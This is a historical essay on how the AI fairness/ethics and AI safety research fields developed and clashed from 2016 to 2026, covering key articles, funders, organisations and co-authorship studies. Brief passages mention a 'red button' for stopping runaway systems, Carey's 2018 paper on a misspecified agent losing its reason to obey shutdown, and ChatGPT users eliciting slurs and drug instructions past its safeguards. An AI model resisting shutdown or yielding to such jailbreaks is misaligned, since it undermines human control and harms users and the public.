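
By June 2016, several publicly known sums fit her phrase "millions of dollars". *The AI Wars* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) review of the year, listed Musk's $10 million and $15 million from a British research charity for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million to the first round of grants from Musk's gift. OpenAI's founders had also pledged $1 billion, but for building AI as well as making it safe.

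Musk's gift fits best, since Crawford named him and its largest grant had gone to Bostrom. Effective altruists had supplied less than a twentieth of the roughly $26 million from Musk, the Leverhulme Trust and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's larger grants, to Russell's centre and to OpenAI, became public only after Crawford's article. Her opening does not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, and in June 2016 there was little money for her to connect with either.

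Crawford's article was openly hostile in some parts but not in others. She mentioned the money to show how much attention the warnings had received. She did not say that donors had bought anyone's conclusions, or that researchers had taken up superintelligence to get grants. The charge of distraction is about priorities, and people can make it against colleagues they respect, as fairness researchers later did among themselves.

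Crawford's remark about affluent white men is different, because it explains a belief by the social position of the people who hold it. That gives readers a reason to discount Bostrom's argument without considering whether it is right. A machine that wiped out humanity would also kill the people she was speaking for. In her defence, she wrote "perhaps", and wealth and safety do affect which dangers people notice first. A public debate led by a few rich men probably would neglect harms that fall on others.

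The article therefore narrowly meets the definition of open hostility. It questions the motives and standing of the people worried about superintelligence as well as their conclusions, but it does not accuse them of dishonesty or urge anyone to stop funding them. Etzioni's quotation about Trump three months later was a harsher personal attack, but it came from a computer scientist.

Other writers repeated Crawford's point less gently. On 12 August, *Forget Skynet* (2016), a post on the website Boing Boing, recommended the article and asked why "rich white guys" feared killer machines when racist software was already in use. The post left out Crawford's hedge and made the wealth and race of the people who were worried its main point.

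### "There is a blind spot in AI research"

On 13 October 2016 Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo put the distraction argument to scientists in a *Nature* comment article, "There is a blind spot in AI research". Their argument, as summarised in the standfirst, was that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

Their tone was milder than the newspaper article's. They didn't mention the race or wealth of the people who feared superintelligence, or Musk's money. They borrowed a line from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written in 2015 that the trouble with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Domingos was an odd ally, since *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), on a website about AI ethics, describes him as sceptical of superintelligence fears and even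 of AI ethics in general.

Crawford and Calo also criticised the sceptics, writing that many researchers who dismissed the singularity because the field was too young were still happy to put nearly untested systems into hospitals and courts. Their quarrel was therefore partly with people like Ng and Etzioni, who agreed with them that superintelligence was a long way off.

Crawford and Calo described three usual responses to the social effects of AI. Companies follow rules and fix problems after complaints, as Google did when its software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers consult the people a product will affect and try to build in their values. Commentators discuss thought experiments, such as superintelligence or the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo considered each response valuable but insufficient. In the first group they included a piece of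 AI safety research, a joint proposal by researchers at Google's DeepMind and Bostrom's institute for a "red button" to stop a system that was getting out of control.

They wanted "social-systems analysis", the study of an AI system together with the institutions and history around it. One example came from a hospital, where researchers had trained a program on patients' records to predict who would develop complications from pneumonia. Because patients with asthma are at high risk, the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the data as people who had needed further care. The program therefore treated asthma patients as low-risk and advised doctors to send them home. Nobody could have found the mistake by checking the calculations, because the records did not mention the hospital rule that caused it.

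Another example was Chicago's use of software to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study published the month before had found that the lists made police more likely to target some people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo suggested that analysts examine the history of the police data and ask residents about it. They also wanted to know whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

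These cases show that AI systems were doing harm and that too few people were studying it, but not that attention to superintelligence was the reason. Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate", but they gave no example of a researcher or funder who had neglected deployed systems as a result. The asthma case also suggests that the two subjects were not always in competition, because a program that does well on its training data and then gives dangerous advice in a new situation is an example of distributional shift, one of the five problems in the *Concrete Problems* paper of that June.

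Crawford and Calo did call for governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in work like that of the coming FAT/ML workshop in New York, which they named as a promising sign. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund followed three months later. The article does not suggest cutting safety researchers' grants to pay for such work, so it does not count as open hostility. Calo had himself signed an open letter from FLI, apparently the one of January 2015. In *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence*, the Stanford page that reports this, he describes the letter's aim as AI that does not "discriminate against people who are disadvantaged or people of color".

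### Replies from AI safety researchers

No safety researcher seems to have answered Crawford by name in 2016, although they were quick to answer other critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left MIRI, was collecting rebuttals by August 2015 in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (2015), with separate entries for Ng and Etzioni. Dafoe and Russell answered Etzioni in 2016. In January 2017 MIRI published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a point-by-point reply to a web developer's sceptical talk. These critics had all said that the danger was unreal or remote, and safety researchers had arguments ready for that, whereas Crawford mainly objected that the wrong people were setting priorities.

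In October 2016 MIRI responded warmly to officials who shared some of her priorities. That month's White House report advised that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The officials reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were right. It could best prepare by tackling present problems of security, privacy and safety while paying for some longer-term research. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called the result "very promising" and was pleased that the report acknowledged the debate about AI risk at all.

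The public comments to the White House also show that scepticism about superintelligence did not always mean hostility to safety research. Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of the idea and blamed the press and famous people outside the field for spreading it. In the same submission he called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and funding for it.

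*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) is the nearest thing to a reply to Crawford. Seth Baum, who had received one of the grants from Musk's gift, quoted her opening as typical of a "presentist" faction, in which he also placed Ng and Etzioni. He contrasted this with a "futurist" faction, which thought that the far future mattered most. He found it ironic that both sides relied on the principle that everyone's life counts equally. Crawford objected to racial bias on that principle, while the futurists neglected racial bias because they also applied the principle to people not yet born.

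Baum groups Crawford with computer scientists whose motives differed from hers. By his account, they avoided talk of superintelligence largely because it was untestable and might damage their respectability, whereas Crawford cared about who was being harmed. But Baum was conciliatory, suggesting that people in both factions who cared about AI's effects on society should unite against those who built it only for intellectual interest. He also suggested that they often begin with present systems, because more people were interested in them.

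He traced the dispute to the rapid improvement of AI after the arrival of deep learning and to the attention that Bostrom's book and various celebrities had brought to the distant future. He did not mention effective-altruist donors. He also cited a 2007 study that described a disagreement among nanotechnology researchers, five years before the Centre for Effective Altruism opened. Most wanted attention and funding to go to existing work, while a minority talked about the far future.

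## Were the two fields separate before 2020?

Baum wanted the two factions to reconcile, but there is little sign that they had ever been close. The founders of FAT/ML did not mention AI safety, and the first round of AI safety grants had little to do with discrimination. Contact between the fields mostly dates from 2016 to 2019, when safety researchers began to cite work on fairness and people from both fields joined the same organisations.

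### How safety researchers classified fairness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, the same month as Crawford's article. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turned to "another class of problem", accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. Near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", they listed fairness, which they described as making sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and gave six references. They expected a "fruitful intersection" between such topics and their own. They used "safety" broadly, to cover discrimination as well as loss of control.

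In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known early paper on AI safety, placed its own work between fairness research and the worry about extinction, and was polite about both. It kept more distance from Bostrom's institute and MIRI than from fairness research, listing them as a "futurist community" that had so far done little with modern machine learning. It also said that talk of superintelligence could lead to imprecise speculation.

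Amodei and his colleagues proposed an experiment close to a problem in fairness research. They suggested training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether it could detect its own errors on noisy or accented speech, which existing systems often got wrong with too much confidence. Wallach's main example in Montreal, the program that took minority names for fakes, was a similar failure. But Amodei and his colleagues wanted to measure a program's uncertainty, while Wallach was concerned about the people it failed.

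The two fields also differed over which systems were dangerous. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations to people usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike systems that control industrial machinery. COMPAS, which ProPublica had investigated the month before, only made recommendations. So a safety researcher could support work on fairness and still consider the systems it studied less dangerous than others.

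*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks neglected. The 2016 paper had sorted accidents by the stage of technical design where something went wrong, which leaves little room for the institution that bought the system or the people it affected.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risk, gives a less flattering explanation of the wide definition. In this account, people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on extinction more respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. They also counted fairness as "short-term safety", although the fields were "almost entirely separate". This is one person's recollection, written years later, but it suggests that shared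 vocabulary is weak evidence that the same people worked in both fields.

### Farquhar's category for ethics

Sebastian Farquhar also included ethics when he estimated spending on AI safety for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in February 2017. His table lists nothing for "AI Ethics" in 2014 or 2015, $190,000 in 2016 and a forecast of $160,000 for 2017. He seems to have switched this row with the one for outreach, because the ethics projects on his list add up to about $170,000 for 2016 and $1.1 million for 2017, the numbers he gives for outreach. Either figure for 2016 is about 3 per cent of his total for that year.

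Farquhar listed three ethics projects for 2016: Conitzer's program for making moral judgements, an Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI researchers, and work in Cambridge on giving AI systems the right values. For 2017 he added $500,000 for Carnegie Mellon University but gave few details. He did not use "ethics" to mean fairness research, and none of his descriptions mentions discrimination.

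His inclusion rules would have excluded most of the FAT/ML researchers. He counted people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety, or whom others in the field identified to him. He left out anyone who worked on auditing or transparency for other reasons, and everyone in near-term policy, which he said was attracting many people from outside "the AI Safety community". So in early 2017 a member of the effective altruism movement already saw a boundary between his community and other people studying AI's effects, but he did not describe them as opponents.

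Farquhar may even have hoped for some of their money. He worried that many academic safety grants would end at the same time in 2018, and thought it might help that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre, "whose exact plans remain unspecified". This was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which later made a small grant to GovAI.

### Organisations that included both fields

Several large technology companies announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. In January 2017 it appointed six independent board members, who are listed in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). They included Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the ACLU, whose Massachusetts branch campaigned against government face surveillance. Deirdre Mulligan later helped write the report on the 2018 Berkeley meeting, and Eric Sears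 worked for the MacArthur Foundation, which supported AI Now's 2017 report. Jason Furman had spoken at the first AI Now symposium. The sixth, Subbarao Kambhampati, represented the AAAI.

Journalists described this board in different ways. Rose told Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) that at its best the Partnership would make scientists think about "human rights and civil liberties". The full headline ended "to Keep AI Safe", again using "safe" in the wider sense. *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017), from the French news agency AFP, repeated Musk's warning that AI could turn on humanity.

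The Partnership on AI added 22 more partners on 16 May 2017 (Data & Society, 2017). They included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Data & Society, the New York research institute founded by danah boyd, the sociologist who later co-chaired FAT*. Another was Upturn, the Washington group run by David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who had spoken at the Montreal workshop. The guests at a recent board retreat in Chicago, listed in the same announcement, included Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's work on COMPAS, and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the proof that followed from that work.

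That October the Partnership on AI admitted AI Now, Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute together. Whittaker complained that month about attention to the distant future, but AI Now still joined an organisation that included people who studied it.

Members of the Partnership did not have to work together. It divided its work into themes, including "Fair, transparent, and accountable AI" and "Safety-critical AI", and the Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would concentrate on the second. The companies that set up the Partnership also had their own reasons to bring in every kind of critic, so its membership list shows little more than that both fields were willing to belong to the same organisation.

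The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in October 2016, was a more serious attempt to study present and future AI in one place. Its funder, the Leverhulme Trust, supports research in every subject. Stephen Cave directed the centre, and its academic director was the philosopher Huw Price, who had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. The Cambridge project on Farquhar's ethics list was part of this centre. The people who started it came mainly from the existential-risk side, but they wanted to cover more than extinction.

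AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New Orleans in early February 2018, about three weeks before the first FAT* conference. Price and Furman were two of the four chairs in New Orleans, and a third, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had won one of the 37 grants from the Future of Life Institute.

The papers came from both fields. Margaret Mitchell and two Google colleagues presented a way of reducing bias in which a second program is trained to predict a person's sex, for example, from the first program's predictions. The first program loses points whenever the second is right, so it learns to make predictions that reveal less. Ryan Carey showed that if designers specify a system's goals incorrectly, it could lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned against describing AI development as a race between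 countries.

This was probably the closest the fields came to sharing a scholarly meeting in these years, but researchers who measured discrimination had their own conference later that month.

### Different subjects and meeting places

The table compares the two fields as they were in the years up to 2018.

| | Fairness research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Early texts | Papers on discrimination in data mining and on fair classification | I. J. Good's 1965 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
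| Main disciplines | Computer science, law, social science | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics |
| Regular meeting places | FAT/ML, then FAT* | Future of Life Institute conferences, MIRI workshops, web forums |
| Typical system | A program that scores or sorts people | An agent that acts on its own to reach a goal |
| Typical failure | More mistakes about one group than another | Doing what the designers specified and not what they wanted |

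The two fields also came to AI for different reasons. Fairness researchers began with discrimination, which courts and civil rights groups had dealt with for decades, and found it in software. In a 2018 paper, Baum explained that many people who worried about superintelligence started from the ethics of the distant future, and that AI mattered to them only if it could change the course of civilisation. He concluded that advanced AI competed for their attention with global warming, nuclear war and future nanotechnology, while near-term AI hardly competed at all.

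This counts against the distraction argument. If Baum was right about donors as well as researchers, an effective altruist who decided against funding AI safety would probably have funded work on another catastrophic risk, not an audit of face-recognition software. Karnofsky's reasons for choosing AI are consistent with this. The objection does not apply to attention from newspapers and parliaments, for which the two subjects did compete, and it may not apply to donors such as Musk, who did not choose causes by the movement's method.

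### The first descriptions of two camps

The earliest known account of two sides is Baum's (2016) article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, published on 6 October 2016, a week before Crawford and Calo's article in *Nature*. Baum reported that AI experts were divided between those who wanted action against superintelligence now, even if it was centuries away, and those who thought fears of it were speculative and premature. He quoted Crawford as an example of the second group.

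Baum thought the two groups shared technical problems. A drone built to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not physically attack anyone. In both cases the designers have to stop a machine from doing harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal. As in his later paper, he blamed the dispute on the publicity superintelligence had received. The only money he mentioned was the high salaries at AI companies, which he said kept experts from working for governments.

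In the 2018 paper, Baum traced the division back much further. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted human-level AI in the field's early days, and when those predictions failed, most researchers turned to programs for narrow tasks. Baum dates the "presentist" faction from this period, decades before FAT/ML. So his two factions were not AI ethics and AI safety, although many readers would now see them that way.

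By January 2019, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) was describing the division in terms closer to today's. It referred to "two camps", and gave privacy and algorithmic bias as typical concerns of the near-term camp. Its abstract called the communities only "seemingly separate" and argued that it was a mistake to see their subjects as disconnected. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that rules and collaborations set up now could affect what happens when AI is far more powerful, and that people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasts. The abstract names no cause for the division and no funder.

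At the third AI, Ethics, and Society conference in February 2020, Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they argued that the labels combined four differences, each a matter of degree.

| Difference | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
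| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far into the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Only the largest harms |

A researcher might be at opposite ends on the first and second questions. If software that treats people unjustly today makes society more unequal for generations, the system is present-day but the harm is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such problems because they belonged to neither camp.

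They also placed institutions on a chart of the first two differences. AI Now was in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. GovAI studied the long-term effects of systems ranging from current to very advanced, and the Leverhulme Centre covered a much wider area than AI Now. So in early 2020 the organisations did not form two neat clusters. However, the chart had only a few points, and its makers worked for two institutions that were either on it or connected to one that was.

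Prunkl and Whittlestone looked for causes in researchers' beliefs, and suggested that the main one might be a tension between working on extreme but usually uncertain harms and on problems that people already understand. Some researchers also thought they owed more to people alive today, or to the worst off, than to future generations. Others disagreed about how fast AI would improve, or doubted that anybody could usefully prepare for machines that did not exist. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Open Philanthropy as an example of a group that prioritised very large effects, but did not suggest that its grants had divided researchers.

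A summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called the divide "artificial" and a "sore and contentious point". It focused mainly on the practical risk that each group would miss relevant work by the other, and it did not mention funding either.

These writers were not well placed to blame the funders. Baum had received a grant from Musk's gift, ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Prunkl's institute. Their silence about money is therefore weak evidence that money did not matter, but better evidence of what critics were saying at the time. Prunkl and Whittlestone reported complaints from the near-term side that the long-term worries were overblown, too speculative and a distraction. If critics had often accused the donors by then, a paper about hostility between the camps would probably have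 mentioned it.

### One field or two?

Prunkl and Whittlestone treated everyone in the dispute as part of one "AI ethics and society" community, which implies that a single field had split into two groups. But they were writing in 2020, after several years of joint conferences and partnerships, and their definition covered anyone who wanted AI to be safe and good for humanity. Almost any two groups that studied AI's effects would count as one field under that definition.

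The dates fit better with two fields that began separately and then met. Fairness research had its own workshop from 2014, and MIRI and Bostrom's institute were years older. No meeting, founding text or known funder united the two fields before 2016. The bodies that included both came later, founded mostly by companies, professional societies and a British charity. Crawford's article, the first attack, appeared just as this contact was beginning, so it did not break up an existing partnership.

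Early evidence suggests that effective-altruist money did not stop the two fields from growing together once they had met. Open Philanthropy's largest early grant to a university funded Russell's centre, whose entry into the Partnership on AI was announced together with AI Now's.

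## When did criticism turn into open hostility?

Open hostility built up between the summer of 2020 and the spring of 2023. In February 2020 the complaints that Prunkl and Whittlestone reported were still about priorities. Some critics then turned from the safety researchers' priorities to their philosophy and politics, and a few people on the safety side were scornful in return. By November 2022 a newcomer to the subject was telling students that the two communities despised each other.

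### 2020: an essay, and a dispute at Google

In July 2020 the American magazine Current Affairs published a long attack on Bostrom, Tegmark and Musk. The essayist contrasted their fear of superintelligence with harms they had overlooked, such as search engines that presented Black women as angry or as sexual objects, and median pay of $2.75 an hour for data labellers. Stuart Russell had given algorithmic bias only a handful of pages in a 300-page book. Tegmark had imagined that brain scans would make trials quicker and fairer, but hadn't considered whose brains the courts would scan.

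Other passages were about the men themselves. The essayist described the debate about superintelligence as full of "techno-libertarians", mostly white and male, whose reasoning began in rationalism and ended in faith. The essayist also suggested that Bostrom's interest in human enhancement was close to eugenics, and Gebru and Torres made a similar connection four years later. The essay fits the definition of open hostility much better than Crawford's 2016 article. The essayist was angry at capitalism and the men's ideas, but did not accuse donors of buying research.

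Gebru lost her job at Google that December. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the dispute began in late November, when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru's manager read the company's objections aloud to her, because Kacholia had told him not to send them. They included complaints that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology.

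Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was settled. She also emailed a list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment at once. Thousands of Google employees and outside experts signed a letter of protest.

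The argument was about how Google reviewed research and treated its staff, not existential risk, but it probably affected the later quarrel. According to Simonite, Gebru's removal made her and others wonder whether the companies that paid for fairness research had ever meant to allow real criticism. The people who distrusted effective-altruist money two years later had already had a bad experience with a different funder.

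Gebru had a low opinion of fears about superintelligence before the dispute began. As a student at Stanford, she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world.

### 2021: attacks on longtermism

Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and it appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021. Roytburg and Miller cite it for the distraction argument, but it is mainly about language models and says little about AI safety. It criticises the race to build larger models, and discusses the models' energy use, the prejudice in their training text, and how easily readers imagine a mind behind fluent sentences.

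Émile Torres led the attack on longtermism that year, in essays for Current Affairs in July and Aeon in October. Torres was an insider who had published an introduction to existential risk in 2017. Torres mainly argued that people who weigh every present problem against trillions of possible future lives can come to see almost any suffering today as trivial. Torres thought this might make longtermism the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

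One of Torres's examples was the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might be more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to have more influence on the future through their work. He was comparing the long-term effects of saving each life, not claiming that one person was worth more than the other. But this reasoning can favour people who are already well off, which would likely trouble people who study discrimination.

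Objections to longtermism do not necessarily count against AI safety. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who sympathises with the safety side, had used longtermist arguments himself, but in a 2024 essay, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, he explained why he had dropped them from public debate. He argued that if AI might kill everyone now alive within years, the case for safety does not need to appeal to people who may live a million years from now. The longtermist argument seemed more necessary in 2021, when many forecasters still expected human-level AI to be decades away.

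### 2022: two factions, and the collapse of FTX

The quarrel had reached the general press by August 2022, when the news site Vox published an article by Kelsey Piper about two "deeply divided" factions working to prevent dangers from AI. Three months later Scott Aaronson, known for his work on quantum computing and then on leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a description of the quarrel that people still quote.

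Aaronson gave a lecture to UT's effective altruism club on 14 November 2022, according to Häggström (2022), and published the transcript on 28 November as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022). He told the students that outsiders assume "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" mean much the same. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to give AI systems the right goals.) He said he had since learned that ethics and alignment were "two communities that despise each other", and compared them to the rival rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

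Aaronson gave two explanations. The first was that people who worry about racist software and people who worry about extinction may each feel that the others are missing the point. The second was that ethics researchers are nearly all on the political left, while alignment researchers are often centrists or libertarians. He did not mention funding as a cause. He admitted that he was oversimplifying, and said he wanted a single field that covered the whole range of worries.

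FTX had filed for bankruptcy three days before the lecture, but Aaronson was probably describing something older. He had been working on AI safety for only about five months and had already noticed the hostility. He had also considered entering his ideas in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, and joked that now the fund was gone, the students could have them for free. The prize money was not the source of his opinions.

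The collapse of FTX seems to have changed what the critics complained about more than how hostile they were. In 2021 Torres was mainly attacking a philosophy. Gebru's Wired article of 30 November 2022 centred on the movement's donors, including Bankman-Fried, the most famous of them. ChatGPT came out the same day, so it cannot have prompted the article. The collapse better explains the timing, although Gebru's quarrel with the companies that build large models was two years old by then.

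Some people took ChatGPT as a reason to stop quarrelling. Within days of its release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had defended AI safety in 2015, wrote on 12 December that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it should join forces. He argued that the companies did not know how to control their systems, and that neither group would get what it wanted until they did.

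### The pause letter of March 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. On 31 March the paper's four authors published a reply on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* identifies the four.

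They agreed with several of the recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021 to help people recognise machine-made text and images. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignored the harms of present systems, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

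They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" was harmful as well as distracting, because it encouraged people to trust systems like ChatGPT too much and to blame the machine for what its builders had done. This is a reasonable worry about how newspapers write about AI, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the letter, whose signatories held the laboratories responsible and asked them to stop.

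They also objected in a footnote that the letter-writers had listed eugenics among things that were only "potentially catastrophic". The wording was careless, but the letter-writers were not defending eugenics, which they had listed as a technology that society had chosen to halt.

The reply does not mention effective altruism, FTX or Open Philanthropy. Its financial complaint is that many academics were "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also came closer than the reply did to an accusation about donors, saying that the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefited FLI's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

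Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support" for the 2023 pause and the founding of DAIR as things the two fields had in common. DAIR's reply to the pause letter is evidence against the first example, at least for the most prominent ethics researchers, who wanted restrictions on the companies but not on FLI's terms.

In a second public statement, in late May, more than 500 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned of a risk of extinction from AI. Häggström lists the responses. In an editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Some critics attacked motives directly, suggesting that people were raising the alarm to draw attention away from the real problems. In a televised debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell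 (not the Mitchell who worked at Google) dismissed the danger as "just science fiction".

Bristow and colleagues wrote that the tensions had existed for several years but had become more noticeable over the previous eighteen months, through press coverage, open letters and social media. They posted their paper in December 2023 and revised it in September 2024, so the change they described would have begun between mid-2022 and the spring of 2023.

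Häggström also describes two attempts to find out whether attention to existential risk hurts AI ethics. In 2023 Erich Grunewald compared several measures of interest in AI ethics, and of resources for it, before and after the open letters, and found that most had risen. In an experiment the same year, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive, because ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI in those months and the experiment measured opinions rather than grants. But the critics had not shown that their field was losing anything.

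### Hostility from the safety side

Yudkowsky was scornful of AI ethics as early as 28 December 2020, less than four weeks after Gebru left Google. He asked on Twitter whether "somebody in 'AI ethics'" was "Terribly Concerned" about something (the capitals and inner quotation marks are his). Häggström calls this one of Yudkowsky's occasional snide remarks.

In August 2023 *Rolling Stone* quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about AI's dangers. Hinton considered the possibility that digital intelligence would replace humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Many safety researchers would agree, and an ethics researcher may well hear the comparison as a dismissal. But he added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people had to confront them urgently. When Gebru and Torres quoted him in their 2024 paper, they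 left out the last 14 words of his statement, which contained this qualification. Häggström calls the cut malicious.

Häggström expected each side to accuse the other equally, but he found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethics research itself, only to the claim that talking about extinction was harmful and ought to stop. However, Häggström has a stake in the dispute, and people who already believe their subject is the most important have less reason to complain about competition.

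Häggström's own essay is also hostile, although it ends with an appeal for unity. He thinks the ethics researchers' arguments against existential risk are so weak that their disbelief needs a psychological explanation. He suggests, among other explanations, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everybody equally. This attributes their lack of fear to left-wing politics, much as Crawford had attributed the fear of superintelligence to the social position of rich white men, and both explanations let a reader skip the argument itself.

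By 2024 the dispute had a third party, the accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who think the main danger is too much regulation. Häggström considers them the common enemy of the other two groups. Torres puts safety researchers in the same family as accelerationists, even those who want to slow AI down, arguing that these researchers would join the race once they believed the technical problem was solved. Häggström rejects this but admits that some evidence supports it, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed warnings about AI and went on racing to build it.

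### Two measurements of the divide

In a study published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged to be relevant. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They scored authors in the same way, using all their papers together.

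Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5 per cent of the safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of the ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. The overall figure, 83.1 per cent, is higher than both, but it agrees with them exactly if it covers only collaborations between two authors without mixed scores. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. The overall figure therefore seems to leave out everyone with a mixed score, about half of the authors. The remaining authors are separate, since only about half of their collaborations would have been within one field if they had chosen their partners at random.

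Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety author with an ethics author. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors.

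Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh posted their study in March 2026 and later revised it. For ethics, they used everything published since 2018 at FAccT and at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference. For safety, they used papers from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously its authors engaged with the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups.

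| Group | Engagement | Combination | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% |

These rules can put a polite paper that disagrees with the other field in the same group as one that attacks its motives. One example in the rules is the objection that discussion of losing control of AI overrates what deployed systems can do, which is a disagreement about facts. So the total of 32 papers in this group does not measure open hostility. Sorting by conference also causes errors, because the AI, Ethics, and Society conference has always accepted safety papers. For example, Carey's 2018 paper on shutdown commands would count as ethics.

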